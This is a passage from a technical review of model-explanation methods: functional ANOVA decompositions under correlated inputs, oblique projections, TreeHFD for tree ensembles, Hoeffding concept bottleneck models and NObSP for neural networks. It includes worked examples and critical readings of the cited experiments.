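As the neighbourhood shrinks, the surrogate's coefficients approach the gradient. Dunipace and Trippa used this to test their method on a neural network trained on 131,072 simulated cases, and found that surrogates with three or four inputs approximated its gradients well. They drew the points around each case from a normal distribution with covariance $\hat\Sigma/n$, where $n$ is the number of cases. Their paper defines $\hat\Sigma$ in one place as the covariance of the data and in another as a sum over all cases, which is $n$ times larger. The points spread about 1/362 as widely as the data under the first definition, and as widely as the data under the second. The first fits their remark that the neighbourhood is very small. Like the gradient, a surrogate fitted in so small a neighbourhood can miss an input's effect where the function has gone flat.

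The surrogate depends on the shape of the neighbourhood as well as its size. The surrogate that sees only $x_2$ has a coefficient of 0.8 when the points are drawn with the data's correlation. If the two inputs vary independently, the coefficient and the share are both zero.

Dunipace and Trippa let the user choose the neighbourhood. They suggest several, including the nearest observed cases, which keep the data's correlations. Another option is to change one input, such as by adding a year to a patient's age, but this does not keep the correlations.

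## Splitting a model's output into effects of single inputs and interactions

The surrogates of the previous section had a fixed form, usually linear. If a surrogate may be any function of a chosen group of inputs $X_A$, the closest one is the conditional expectation $m = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_A]$, the average output among cases with the same values on those inputs. For any other function $g$ of $X_A$,

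$$\mathbb{E}(f - g)^2 = \mathbb{E}(f - m)^2 + \mathbb{E}(m - g)^2 .$$

The cross term vanishes because, for a fixed $X_A$, $f - m$ averages to zero and $m - g$ is constant. The error is therefore smallest when $g = m$. Conditional expectation is an orthogonal projection because the remainder $f - m$ is uncorrelated with every function of $X_A$ and applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once. In the correlated-inputs example, the projection of $X_1$ onto functions of $X_2$ is $0.8\,X_2$. Because the inputs are normal, no nonlinear function of $X_2$ has a smaller error.

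The functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition combines many such projections. It expresses a model as the sum of a constant, one function for each input, one for each pair of inputs, and so on up to a function of all the inputs.

### Independent inputs

Wassily Hoeffding (1948) built the decomposition for independent inputs by projecting and subtracting:

$$f_\varnothing = \mathbb{E}[f], \qquad f_i = \mathbb{E}[f \mid X_i] - f_\varnothing, \qquad f_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[f \mid X_i, X_j] - f_i - f_j - f_\varnothing .$$

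Each component is what a group of inputs explains beyond its smaller subgroups. For any group $A$, the steps combine into one formula:

$$f_A = \sum_{B \subseteq A} (-1)^{|A| - |B|}\, \mathbb{E}[f \mid X_B] .$$

When the inputs are independent, the components are uncorrelated, so their variances sum to the variance of the output. The share $\mathrm{Var}(f_A)/\mathrm{Var}(f)$ is the Sobol index of the group $A$.

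For example, if $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ and the inputs are independent standard normals, then $\mathbb{E}[f \mid X_1] = X_1$, because $X_2$ has mean zero whatever the value of $X_1$. The components are $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$. Each has variance 1, a third of the total.

Ranking the inputs requires one number for each, so the interaction has to be assigned to the inputs. Counting it in full for both gives each input two thirds, so the shares sum to four thirds. Dividing it equally gives each input $\tfrac13 + \tfrac16 = \tfrac12$.

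Equal division also produces Shapley values. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, use this form for a single prediction, which they trace to work by Art Owen and Clémentine Prieur:

$$\phi_i(x) = \sum_{A \ni i} \frac{f_A(x_A)}{|A|} .$$

At $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 2$, the main effects are 1 and 2 and the interaction is 2. Each input gets half of the interaction, so the attributions are 2 and 3. If the inputs are independent, these are the usual SHAP values, which KernelSHAP finds by a weighted fit. The decomposition contains more information than the SHAP values, because an attribution of 2 could be a main effect of 2 or, as here, a main effect of 1 plus half of an interaction.

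### What correlation breaks

Now let the two inputs have correlation 0.8. The expected value of $X_2$ is then $0.8X_1$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid X_1] = 1.8\,X_1 + 0.8\,X_1^2 .$$

The component for $x_1$ includes part of what $x_2$ contributes, and vice versa. Each accounts for 86% of the output's variance. The formula for the interaction subtracts this overlap, so it contains the term $-0.8(x_1 + x_2)$, which is a sum of single-input effects, not an interaction. The interaction component's variance is 58% of the total, and the three shares sum to 230%.

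*Generalized ANOVA Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (Chastaing, 2011) describes the classical Sobol indices as difficult to interpret when inputs are dependent. Xu and Gertner had earlier proposed splitting each input's variance into a correlated and an uncorrelated part, but only for linear models with linear dependence.

### Hierarchical orthogonality

The standard repair gives up some of the orthogonality. It requires each component to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller group of its own inputs:

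$$\mathbb{E}[f_A(X_A) \mid X_B] = 0 \quad \text{for every } B \subsetneq A .$$

An interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ cannot contain anything that either input could explain alone, though the main effects of $x_1$ and $x_2$ may still correlate with each other. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, in *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026), trace this constraint to Charles Stone's work on splines (1994). Giles Hooker (2007) recast the problem as least squares, choosing the components that satisfy the constraint and whose sum is as close as possible to $f$. The solution is unique if the inputs lie in a box and their joint density has a positive lower bound and a finite upper bound there. Normally distributed inputs don't meet this condition, though later work covers some unbounded distributions.

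For $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ with correlation 0.8, the constraint gives a constant of 0.8 and

$$f_1 = x_1 + 0.49\,(x_1^2 - 1), \qquad f_{12} = x_1x_2 - 0.49\,(x_1^2 + x_2^2) + 0.18,$$

with $f_2$ of the same form as $f_1$. The coefficient 0.49 is $\rho/(1+\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation.

| Share of the output's variance | Independent inputs | Correlation 0.8, conditional expectations | Correlation 0.8, hierarchical orthogonality |
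|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ alone | 33% | 86% | 28% |
| $x_2$ alone | 33% | 86% | 28% |
| Interaction | 33% | 58% | 2% |
| Covariances between components | 0% | −130% | 42% |

The variances of the components still don't add up to 100% without the covariance between the two main effects, which is the only one left.

The interaction has almost disappeared, although the model's formula is the same. When two inputs are nearly equal, their product is close to the average of their squares, which a sum of single-input functions can reproduce. The interaction's small share is correct for cases that resemble the data, but it would mislead someone who wants to change $x_1$ alone, because raising $x_1$ by 1 changes the output by $1 + x_2$ at any correlation. The attributions for the observation $(1, 2)$ also change, from 2 and 3 to 0.87 and 3.33, and the constant 0.8 makes up the rest of the output.

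### Oblique projections

Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, derive the decomposition from the geometry of the function space instead of a constrained optimisation. They build one space $V_A$ for each group of inputs. $V_\varnothing$ contains the constants and $V_1$ the functions of $x_1$ with mean zero. $V_{12}$ contains the functions of both inputs that are orthogonal to everything in $V_\varnothing$, $V_1$ and $V_2$, and the construction continues in the same way for larger groups. Their main theorem is that, under two assumptions,

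$$L^2(X) = \bigoplus_{A} V_A ,$$

where $L^2(X)$ is the set of functions of the inputs with finite variance. The direct sum means that every such function has exactly one expression as a sum of one element from each space. Where Hooker's theorem also applies, the components are the same as his, because these spaces satisfy hierarchical orthogonality.

The first assumption rules out perfect functional dependence among the inputs. A credit model that takes income, debt and the debt-to-income ratio violates it, because income and debt determine the ratio.

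The second assumption limits the statistical dependence between inputs. It requires a matrix with one row and one column for each group of inputs to be positive definite. The diagonal entries are 1, and the entry for any two different groups is the negative of the largest correlation between a function of one group and a function of the other, after removing whatever their shared inputs explain. For two inputs, this only requires the largest correlation to be below 1, and it is 0.8 in the correlated-inputs example.

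The second condition becomes harder to meet as inputs are added, although the paper describes its conditions as "very mild". For three normally distributed inputs with the same positive correlation between every pair, the matrix is positive definite only if that correlation is below one third. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the decomposition can exist at correlations well above one third, although this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

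The direct sum defines a projector $\mathbb{M}_A$ that keeps the components whose inputs all belong to $A$ and deletes the rest. Like the conditional expectation $\mathbb{E}_A$, it maps any model to a function of $X_A$ and leaves functions of $X_A$ unchanged. The two differ in what they send to zero. Conditional expectation deletes only what is uncorrelated with every function of $X_A$. $\mathbb{M}_A$ deletes every component that involves an input outside $A$, even if that component correlates with $X_A$, so it is an oblique projector. Replacing one with the other in Hoeffding's formula gives the components for dependent inputs:

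$$f_A = \sum_{B \subseteq A} (-1)^{|A|-|B|}\, \mathbb{M}_B f .$$

Il Idrissi and colleagues prove that conditional expectations give the same components for every model only if the inputs are independent. (NObSP, a method for neural networks, also uses oblique projections, in a network's last layer.)

### The ignored input

For $f = x_1$ and correlation 0.8, projecting onto the second input gives

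$$\mathbb{E}_2 f = 0.8\,x_2, \qquad \mathbb{M}_2 f = 0 .$$

At $x_2 = 2$ these are 1.6 and 0. The only nonzero component of the decomposition is $f_1 = x_1$, so at $x_1 = 1$ the attributions are 1 and 0.

The result holds for any model that ignores an input. Such a model is a function of the remaining inputs and has a decomposition that uses only those. Since the decomposition is unique, the ignored input has no component.

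Hierarchical orthogonality involves only averages over the actual distribution of the data. It therefore avoids crediting an input with the effects of correlated inputs, as conditional averaging does, and avoids the artificial combinations of inputs that marginal averaging uses. However, the main effects depend on the correlations between inputs, as the product example showed.

Il Idrissi and colleagues also measure how much the choice of projector matters, using a group's "dependence effect", which is the variance of the difference between the oblique and orthogonal projections onto $V_A$. For the ignored input, it is $0.8^2 = 0.64$.

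They split each group's contribution to the output's variance into a structural part, the variance of its component, and a correlative part, its covariances with other components. In the example with the product, the structural part of $x_1$ is 28% and the correlative part is 21%. Correlative parts can be negative. For $f = x_1 - x_2$ with correlation 0.8, the output's variance is 0.4, so each input has a structural part of 250% and a correlative part of −200%. These add up to a reasonable 50% for each input, but neither part is a share in the ordinary sense.

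### Explicit components

Any regression method can estimate a conditional expectation. The oblique projections are harder to estimate because each one depends on all the spaces at once. Il Idrissi and colleagues named estimation as the main obstacle to using them.

For inputs that take finitely many values, the 2026 paper on categorical inputs solves the problem with a formula. With two yes/no inputs, the interaction component must be a multiple of

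$$\varphi_{12}(x_1, x_2) = \frac{\pm 1}{p(x_1, x_2)},$$

with a plus sign where the inputs agree and a minus sign where they differ. Averaging over $x_2$ at a fixed $x_1$ multiplies each term by its conditional probability, which cancels the denominator up to a constant. The remaining $+1$ and $-1$ sum to zero, so the component is orthogonal to every function of $x_1$, and by symmetry to every function of $x_2$.

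Suppose a model has two binary inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, which agree in 90% of cases. The model returns 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The constant term is 0.45. Each main effect is $+0.25$ for a 1 and $-0.25$ for a 0, and the interaction is $+0.05$ where the inputs agree and $-0.45$ where they differ. These terms add up to the model's output in all four cases.

Ferrere and colleagues can compute every interaction exactly when the inputs have up to about 10,000 possible combinations of categories, which allows for 13 yes/no inputs. Beyond that, their method guarantees the main effects and puts everything else into one residual. They applied it to a network trained on black-and-white MNIST digits to find which pixels in an image of an 8 affected the probability of a 3. Pixels on the right, where the two digits overlap, raised that probability, and pixels on the left,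 which close the loops of the 8, lowered it.

The decomposition is unique only if every combination of categories has positive probability, which is rarely true of real tables. If two inputs always have the same value, the data can't distinguish $f = x_1$ from $f = x_2$, and the effect may be attributed to either input. Ferrere and colleagues then choose the decomposition with the simplest interactions, which is a convention rather than a finding about the model.

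In their paper on continuous inputs, Ferrere and colleagues replace the signs with polynomials that integrate to zero, and the probabilities with densities. The decomposition then reduces to a least-squares problem for the coefficients. In their experiments, single-input and pair effects often captured most of the output's variance. They leave open how many polynomials to use and how fast the estimates converge.

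### TreeHFD

Decision trees make the problem easier because their predictions are constant within rectangular regions. An earlier algorithm by Lengerich and colleagues (2020) uses this property but requires the distribution of the inputs. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) presents an algorithm that needs only a sample of data and access to the trees.

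TreeHFD handles each tree separately. It collects all the thresholds at which the tree splits an input and cuts that input's range into intervals there. Combining the intervals of several inputs gives a grid, and each component $\mu_A$ takes one unknown value per cell of its grid. The algorithm then chooses these values to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big(T - \sum_A \mu_A\Big)^2 + \sum_A \sum_{j \in A} \sum_{C} \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\mu_A\, \mathbf{1}\{X_{A \setminus j} \in C\}\big]\Big)^2 ,$$

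where $T$ is the tree's prediction and $C$ runs over the cells of the grid without input $j$. The first term requires the components to add up to the tree. The second penalises any component whose average within such a cell isn't zero, which is hierarchical orthogonality on a grid. With a data sample, the expectations become averages and cell counts (with some reweighting of the penalties), so the whole task is a least-squares problem. Adding the components of all the trees gives the decomposition of the ensemble.

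The computation grows in proportion to the number of cases but exponentially with the depth of the trees. The method therefore suits boosted ensembles such as XGBoost, which use shallow trees, and has to prune the deep trees of a random forest. By default, it includes interactions only between pairs of inputs. Bénard's convergence proof assumes interactions up to the full depth of the trees, so users should check how much of the prediction the components fail to reproduce.

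### Testing it against a known answer

Bénard simulated six standard normal inputs with correlation 0.5 between every pair and the function

$$m(x) = \sin(2\pi x_1) + x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 ,$$

which ignores $x_5$ and $x_6$. He trained XGBoost with 100 trees on 5,000 noisy cases. The comparison was with TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for Shapley values of tree ensembles, in the version that also reports interactions. The table gives the mean squared error of each estimated component against the exact decomposition, next to the component's own variance:

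| Component | Variance | TreeHFD error | TreeSHAP error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| $x_2$ | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| $x_3$ | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| $x_5$ (ignored) | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| $x_3$ and $x_4$ | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.27 |

TreeHFD's error for the interactions is about 9% of their variance, compared with 60% to 78% for TreeSHAP. TreeHFD did worse with a random forest than with XGBoost, and its error for the interaction of $x_3$ and $x_4$ was 0.29 with the random forest.

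TreeSHAP is not designed to estimate this decomposition, so its larger errors are expected. Surprisingly, it came closer to this decomposition than to the ones that follow from conditional or marginal Shapley values, except for $x_2$, where the marginal version was closer. Bénard takes this as evidence of a strong connection between TreeSHAP and this decomposition. Part of TreeSHAP's distance from the marginal version may come from a constant offset, though. The marginal main effect of $x_3$ is constant at $-0.5$, so reporting zero would give an error of 0.25, and TreeSHAP's error was 0.24. TreeSHAP also doesn't converge to the exact decomposition. Its summed error stayed near 1.2 as the sample grew from 1,000 to 10,000 cases, while TreeHFD's fell from 0.55 to 0.14.

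Bénard also tested explainable boosting machines (EBM), which are additive models fitted directly to data rather than explanations of an existing model. They estimated the relevant components about as well as TreeHFD but gave small effects to the two ignored inputs. With 40,000 cases, EBM's combined error on those inputs had levelled off at 0.025, compared with 0.0006 for TreeHFD.

### Real tables

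On nine public datasets, the main effects and pair interactions from TreeHFD reproduced XGBoost's predictions with an error of 0.1% to 3% of the predictions' variance, even on a nutrition dataset where XGBoost explained only 20% of the variance in the outcome. To check orthogonality, Bénard computed the correlation between each sizeable interaction and its own main effects. The largest correlation in any dataset was 0.07 for TreeHFD, while the largest per dataset for TreeSHAP ranged from 0.13 to 0.9, so TreeSHAP's interactions were substantially mixed with main effects.

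In the California Housing data, TreeHFD's curve for longitude has a clear peak at the San Francisco Bay Area. TreeSHAP's curve barely shows the peak, because TreeSHAP leaves part of the effect in the interaction between longitude and latitude. The variance of that interaction is 16% of the variance of the predictions under TreeSHAP and 4% under TreeHFD. The smaller figure is partly due to the shape of California, which runs from north-west to south-east, so that longitude and latitude are strongly correlated. As with the product of two correlated inputs, a small interaction doesn't mean that the longitude curve gives the change in price from moving a house east at a fixed latitude.

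### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model classifies an image in two steps. It first scores the image on a list of concepts described in words, such as "markings and lanes for traffic", and then computes the class from those scores. The second step is usually a linear function with few non-zero coefficients, so that people can read it. Because concept scores correlate, the linear function may give weight to concepts unrelated to the class. In one of the tests below, a linear model for small photographs used "horse's foot" as evidence for a frog.

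Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, replace the linear step with a sum of curves, each depending on a single concept. CLIP, a vision-language model, produces the scores by comparing the image with each phrase. For each class, they fit an XGBoost model to the scores, decompose it with TreeHFD and keep the concepts whose components have the largest variance. They then refit with only those concepts, requiring most effects to be either increasing or decreasing. The resulting sum of curves is the classifier, so the decomposition is part of the model rather than an explanation added afterwards.

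They also tested whether the method selects irrelevant concepts by adding decoys, made from the scores of real concepts plus noise. A decoy correlates with the class but adds no information, like the ignored input in the correlated-inputs example. With an average of five concepts per class:

| Dataset (classes) | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, TreeHFD | Decoys among selected concepts, linear | Decoys among selected concepts, TreeHFD |
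|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (2) | 0.575 | 0.677 | 78% | 0% |
| xView (3) | 0.906 | 0.942 | 59% | 0% |
| EuroSAT (10) | 0.830 | 0.864 | 50% | 0% |
| RESISC (45) | 0.835 | 0.845 | 42% | 3.5% |
| CUB (200) | 0.441 | 0.404 | 72% | 24% |
| ImageNet (1,000) | 0.412 | 0.605 | 72% | 3.8% |

Bénard and colleagues prove that the exact decomposition gives an irrelevant concept no component. The proof concerns the true relation between scores and classes, but the trees have to learn that relation from a sample. CUB, a collection of bird photographs, has only 30 images per class, so the trees presumably rely on some decoys there, and TreeHFD correctly reports this reliance. With ten concepts per class, the share of decoys on CUB rose to 33%, and the linear model was slightly more accurate on both CUB and RESISC.

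The decoys also represent only one type of leakage. A concept's score may contain information about the class that no concept on the list describes, and the method can't remove that, as the paper acknowledges.

A final experiment used the same procedure to explain an existing object detector for aerial photographs. The additive model was fitted to the detector's own class scores for vehicles, aircraft and boats. With three concepts per class, it agreed with the detector's classifications 88% of the time, compared with 48% for a linear model. With ten concepts, agreement rose to 93% for the additive model and 88% for the linear one. Even then, between 20% and 27% of the variance in the detector's scores remained unexplained, depending on the class. The detector never receives the concept scores as inputs, so the guarantee about ignored inputs applies here only to the trees that imitate it.

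## Oblique projections in a neural network's last layer

In most neural networks, the last step is linear. The earlier layers turn an input $x$ into a vector of activations $z$, and the final layer computes the output as $\hat y = w^\top z + b$, where $w$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant. In a classifier, this output is the score of a class before its conversion into a probability. Over a sample of cases, the predictions are therefore a linear combination of activations, and linear algebra can split them into effects of single inputs. In *NObSP* (Nonlinear Oblique Subspace Projections), Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) use this property to compute oblique projections from activations instead of function spaces.

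### From isolated inputs to curves

The method needs a trained network and a sample of $N$ cases, with each input standardised to have mean zero. To study input $k$, the analyst first runs the network with input $k$ at its real values and every other input set to zero. The activations of the last hidden layer form a matrix $Z_k$ with one row per case. The analyst then runs the network with only input $k$ set to zero, which gives a second matrix, $Z_{(k)}$.

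After centring, each column of these matrices is a list of $N$ numbers, just like the list of predictions. The columns of $Z_k$ span the patterns that the activations can form from input $k$ alone, and the columns of $Z_{(k)}$ span those they can form from the other inputs. The projector onto the first span along the second is

$$P_k = Z_k\,(Z_k^\top Q Z_k)^{\dagger} Z_k^\top Q, \qquad Q = I - Z_{(k)}\,(Z_{(k)}^\top Z_{(k)})^{\dagger} Z_{(k)}^\top ,$$

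where $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none. $Q$ removes everything that the columns of $Z_{(k)}$ can reproduce. If the two spans share nothing except zero, $P_k$ leaves the first unchanged and sends the second to zero. Applied to the predictions, it gives the contribution of input $k$ in each case.

$P_k$ has $N$ rows and $N$ columns, which is too many for a large sample, but regression in two stages gives the same result. The first stage regresses both the predictions and the columns of $Z_k$ on $Z_{(k)}$ and keeps the remainders. The second regresses the remainder of the predictions on the remainders of $Z_k$. Its coefficients $\beta_k$ define a curve,

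$$g_k(x_k) = \tilde z_k^\top \beta_k ,$$

where $\tilde z_k$ is the centred activation vector when only $x_k$ is active. Both stages include a small penalty $\lambda$ on squared coefficients, so that a solution exists even if some columns are redundant. The part of the prediction that the curves don't reproduce is the residual, which Caicedo and colleagues interpret as interactions.

With $d$ activations, the two-stage version reduces the computation per input from the order of $N^2d + N^3$ to $Nd^2 + d^3$. For 4,000 cases and 200 activations, this is a 400-fold reduction. Its coefficients also apply to new cases, but each input needs its own run of the network, so explaining one case with 124 inputs takes 124 runs.

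### The ignored input

Suppose the network in the correlated-inputs example has two activations, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with weights 1 and 0. For $x_2$, the first stage removes $x_1$ from the predictions, which leaves nothing for the second stage to explain, so the curve is flat. For $x_1$, the first stage reduces both the prediction and the activation to $x_1 - 0.8\,x_2$, so the second stage gives a coefficient of 1. At $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 2$, the attributions are therefore 1 and 0.

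The same holds for any network that ignores an input. Setting that input to zero does not change any prediction, so the final layer's own weights reproduce all the predictions from $Z_{(k)}$, and $Q$ removes those predictions. The curve is therefore flat regardless of the correlations, apart from a tiny effect of the penalty.

However, a flat curve doesn't show that the network ignores an input. Let the output be $x_1x_2$, again with correlation 0.8. One network could compute it from two squares, as

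$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2 .$$

Both activations equal $x_1^2$ when $x_2$ is zero and $x_2^2$ when $x_1$ is zero. The curve for $x_1$ is then $0.49\,(x_1^2 - 1)$, the main effect that the functional ANOVA decomposition also gives for this product. Together, the two curves account for 95% of the output's variance. Another network could compute the product in an earlier layer and pass it on as a single activation. That activation is zero whenever either input is zero, so both curves are flat and the residual contains the entire output.

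NObSP explains the two networks differently, even though they make the same prediction for every input. This is a problem because the curves are meant to show how the output depends on an input, and that dependence is identical in both networks. The difference might still be acceptable to an analyst interested in the network's internal representation.

The first network also contradicts a step in the paper's proof, which claims that the projection removes all interactions from the curves. The projection removes only what $Z_{(k)}$ can express, and an interaction that involves input $k$ may lie outside that span. Pena-Campos, Patino and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieving interpretability to support vector machine regression models in dynamic system identification*, acknowledge this leakage in a related version of the method. They argue that if a model contains the term $\cos(x_1 + x_2)$, the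 curve for $x_1$ will include $\cos(x_1)$, as if $x_2$ were zero. Least squares adds a smaller amount, which for independent standard normal inputs and sufficiently flexible activations is $0.61\cos(x_1)$, the average over $x_2$.

### Support vector machines

Researchers used the method to explain support vector machines before they applied it to neural networks. A support vector machine predicts from a weighted sum of similarities between a new case and training cases. *Functional form estimation using oblique projection matrices for LS-SVM regression models* (Caicedo, Varon and colleagues, 2019) uses columns of these similarities where the neural-network version uses activations.

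Their experiments included correlated inputs, which oblique projection is designed to handle. In one simulation, ten inputs had correlation 0.8 with one another, and the outcome was a sum of curves in the first four. They compared the results with those of COSSO, a regression method that fits curves and drops unnecessary ones. The median errors for the four real curves were lower than COSSO's (0.16, 0.19, 0.28 and 0.86, compared with 0.25, 0.53, 0.34 and 1.30), although the support vector machine fitted the overall function less well.

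The six irrelevant inputs received small but non-zero curves, with median errors of 0.14 to 0.19, whereas COSSO's median error was zero for all six. The fitted machine had no way to select inputs and probably used all ten to some extent, so this doesn't conflict with the result for ignored inputs.

This early version could explain new cases only in batches at least as large as the dimension of the largest span. In a second simulation that dimension was 45, and the error levelled off at about 45 cases. Pena-Campos and colleagues avoid the need for a batch by storing coefficients, as the neural-network version does. They also warn that the projections can become numerically unstable when correlations are extremely high.

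### A test with known curves

For neural networks, the main quantitative evidence comes from 1,000 simulated cases with five inputs. The outcome is $|x_1| + x_2^3 + e^{x_3} + \sin(2x_4)$ plus a little noise, so $x_5$ has no effect. Caicedo and colleagues trained networks on 80% of the cases with three random seeds, then used the remaining 20% to compare the estimated contributions with the true curves. The recovery score is the share of a true curve's variance that the estimate reproduces, averaged over the four relevant inputs.

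| Method | Recovery of the true curves | Average size of attribution to $x_5$ | Share of the output's variance reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| NObSP | 0.989 | 0.009 | 0.975 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.966 | 0.014 | 1.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.922 | 0.022 | 1.000 |

The true function is a sum of single-input curves, the form NObSP assumes. If the trained network had also been exactly additive, all three methods would have returned its curves, up to constants and numerical error, and scored the same. Plotting the network's output on isolated inputs would have given the same result without any projection, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

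The gaps in the table must therefore come mostly from interactions that the networks learned although the true function has none. KernelSHAP and integrated gradients divide these interactions among the inputs case by case, so their attributions scatter around a curve. NObSP allows only one value of $g_k$ for each value of $x_k$ and moves much of the rest to the residual. Because the score compares attributions with the formula that generated the data, a method scores better if it filters out the network's mistakes. This filtering helps someone who wants to learn about the data, but someone who wants to know what the network does also needs to see the mistakes.

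### Real tables

On nine public datasets, integrated gradients had the highest faithfulness correlation throughout, with a three-way tie on the Iris flower data. This measure compares the ranking of inputs by attribution with their ranking by how much the prediction changes when one resets each to a baseline. NObSP beat KernelSHAP on four datasets and lost on four:

| Dataset | Inputs | NObSP | KernelSHAP | Integrated gradients |
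|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 0.946 | 0.922 | 0.981 |
| Wine | 13 | 0.916 | 0.980 | 0.991 |
| Adult | 124 | 0.861 | 0.819 | 0.986 |
| German Credit | 61 | 0.764 | 0.756 | 0.962 |
| Bank Marketing | 51 | 0.847 | 0.836 | 0.978 |
| Covertype | 54 | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.954 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.912 | 0.956 | 0.987 |
| California Housing | 8 | 0.878 | 0.934 | 0.991 |

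Caicedo and colleagues reply that no measure is neutral, and that such tests favour methods that give each input a single score. Integrated gradients also starts from the same type of baseline that the test uses.

The second test compares pairs of real cases that differ mainly in one input, so no inputs need to be reset. It correlates the difference in output with the difference in that input's attribution. NObSP did best on Iris and Breast Cancer, and KernelSHAP did best or tied for best on the other seven datasets. On Adult, the correlation was 0.63 for NObSP and 0.86 for both other methods.

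### Isolated inputs and overlapping spans

NObSP's isolated inputs are unrealistic cases, like those behind partial dependence plots, which apply marginal averaging to one input at a time. Caicedo and colleagues claim that NObSP avoids such cases. In the correlated-inputs example, $x_1 = 2$ is 3.3 standard deviations from the typical $x_1$ when $x_2 = 0$. In the Adult data, an isolated case is a person with a real age and average or zero values in all 123 other columns. NObSP uses the activations for these cases only to build the spans, and still projects predictions for real cases. Even so, two networks with the same predictions on all real data can have different curves if one has strange activations on isolated inputs.

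The uniqueness theorem requires the two spans to share nothing except zero. If they share anything else, the first stage removes the shared part from the curve for input $k$, even if the network relies on that input.

Categorical attributes make such overlap likely. The Adult network receives each category as a separate yes/no column, and the columns for one attribute add up to one, so any one can be calculated from the others. If the activations can reconstruct a column from the rest, its curve is nearly flat. This could happen to every column of an attribute, and the attribute's effect would then appear only in the residual. This may partly explain the weak result on Adult in the test with pairs, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

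Small samples have a similar effect. Iris leaves 120 cases for calibration, fewer than the 200 activations in the network's last hidden layer. If the activations for the other inputs vary enough, they can reproduce any pattern over those 120 cases, including all the predictions.

Where spans overlap, the paper relies on the penalty $\lambda$ to select one solution. The solution is unique for a given $\lambda$ but can change with it. Suppose a model returns $x_1 + x_2$, and $x_2$ accounts for all but one ten-millionth of the variance of $x_1$. Without a penalty, the coefficient of $x_1$ is 1. With 1,000 cases, it is 0.99 for $\lambda = 10^{-6}$ and 0.50 for $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, the two ends of the range that Caicedo and colleagues call typical. Two inputs are rarely this similar, but combinations of activations may well be when a layer has hundreds of them.

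### Image maps

For images, a version called NObSP-CAM treats the channels of the last convolutional layer as inputs. A channel is a grid of numbers that records how strongly a learned pattern appears at each place in the image. The network averages each grid $F_c$ to a single number $z_c$ and computes the score of a class $q$ from these averages. NObSP-CAM estimates each channel's contribution $g_{c,q}$ and produces a heat map,

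$$M_q(h, w) = \sum_c F_c(h, w)\,\max\big(g_{c,q}(z_c),\, 0\big).$$

However, networks of this type already have an exact sum over channels:

$$\hat y_q = b_q + \sum_c W_{qc}\, z_c ,$$

where $W_{qc}$ is the weight of channel $c$ in the final layer. If no channel is a linear combination of the others, the projection just returns $W_{qc} z_c$ minus its average. GradCAM, the standard method in the comparison, weights channels by the gradient of the class score, which here is $W_{qc}$ divided by the number of grid cells. The paper advertises that NObSP-CAM needs no backward pass (the computation that yields gradients), but for these networks GradCAM doesn't need one either.

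The heat map also gives extra weight to active channels, because it multiplies each channel's grid by a contribution that already grows with the grid's average. If two channels have equal weights and averages of 1 and 2, their contributions to the exact sum are in the ratio 1 to 2, but their contributions to the heat map, ignoring centring, are in the ratio 1 to 4.

The median calibration time was 6.7 seconds for ResNet-18, which has 512 channels, and less than a second for a network with 440. For the two networks with 1,280 channels, the medians were 14 and 25 minutes, and the longest run took 2.7 hours. DermaMNIST, one of the datasets, has only about 1,000 validation images for calibration. With 1,280 channels and 1,000 images, each channel's averages are generally an exact combination of the others', so every contribution would be zero without the penalty. Caicedo and colleagues defend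 small calibration sets by arguing that activations have few independent directions, but in that case many channels are combinations of others and the uniqueness theorem doesn't apply.

NObSP-CAM's maps nevertheless performed nearly as well as GradCAM's in a test that covers up the most highlighted regions step by step and measures how far the probability of the class falls. Over six datasets and four networks, GradCAM averaged 0.606 and NObSP-CAM scored 0.011 lower, with a 95% interval of 0.009 to 0.012 for the difference. In the 12 combinations that the paper analyses separately, GradCAM scored significantly higher in six, and the other six showed no significant difference.

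The test images came from the same validation split as the calibration images, which could favour NObSP-CAM. Caicedo and colleagues disclose this but argue that any advantage was limited, because NObSP-CAM still scored below GradCAM. The lower score shows only that any advantage was too small to put NObSP-CAM ahead, so the gap could be wider on new images.

The same experiments show that a sparse map, one that concentrates on a few places, is not necessarily faithful. Eigen-CAM, which weights channels by their main direction of variation, gave the sparsest maps in every configuration, but its average deletion score, 0.572, was the lowest. For one network on DermaMNIST, its sparseness was 0.775 and its deletion score 0.460, compared with 0.624 and 0.516 for GradCAM. For ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 photographs, however, Eigen-CAM also had the highest deletion score.

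### Contributions as a search key

Caicedo and colleagues also used the list of channel contributions to find training images that resemble a new one. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, on average 71% of an image's eight nearest neighbours belonged to its class, compared with 65% when they searched by raw activations. But they computed the contributions for the network's predicted class, so the list already contains information about the prediction. A fairer comparison would be with training images that the network gives the same label.

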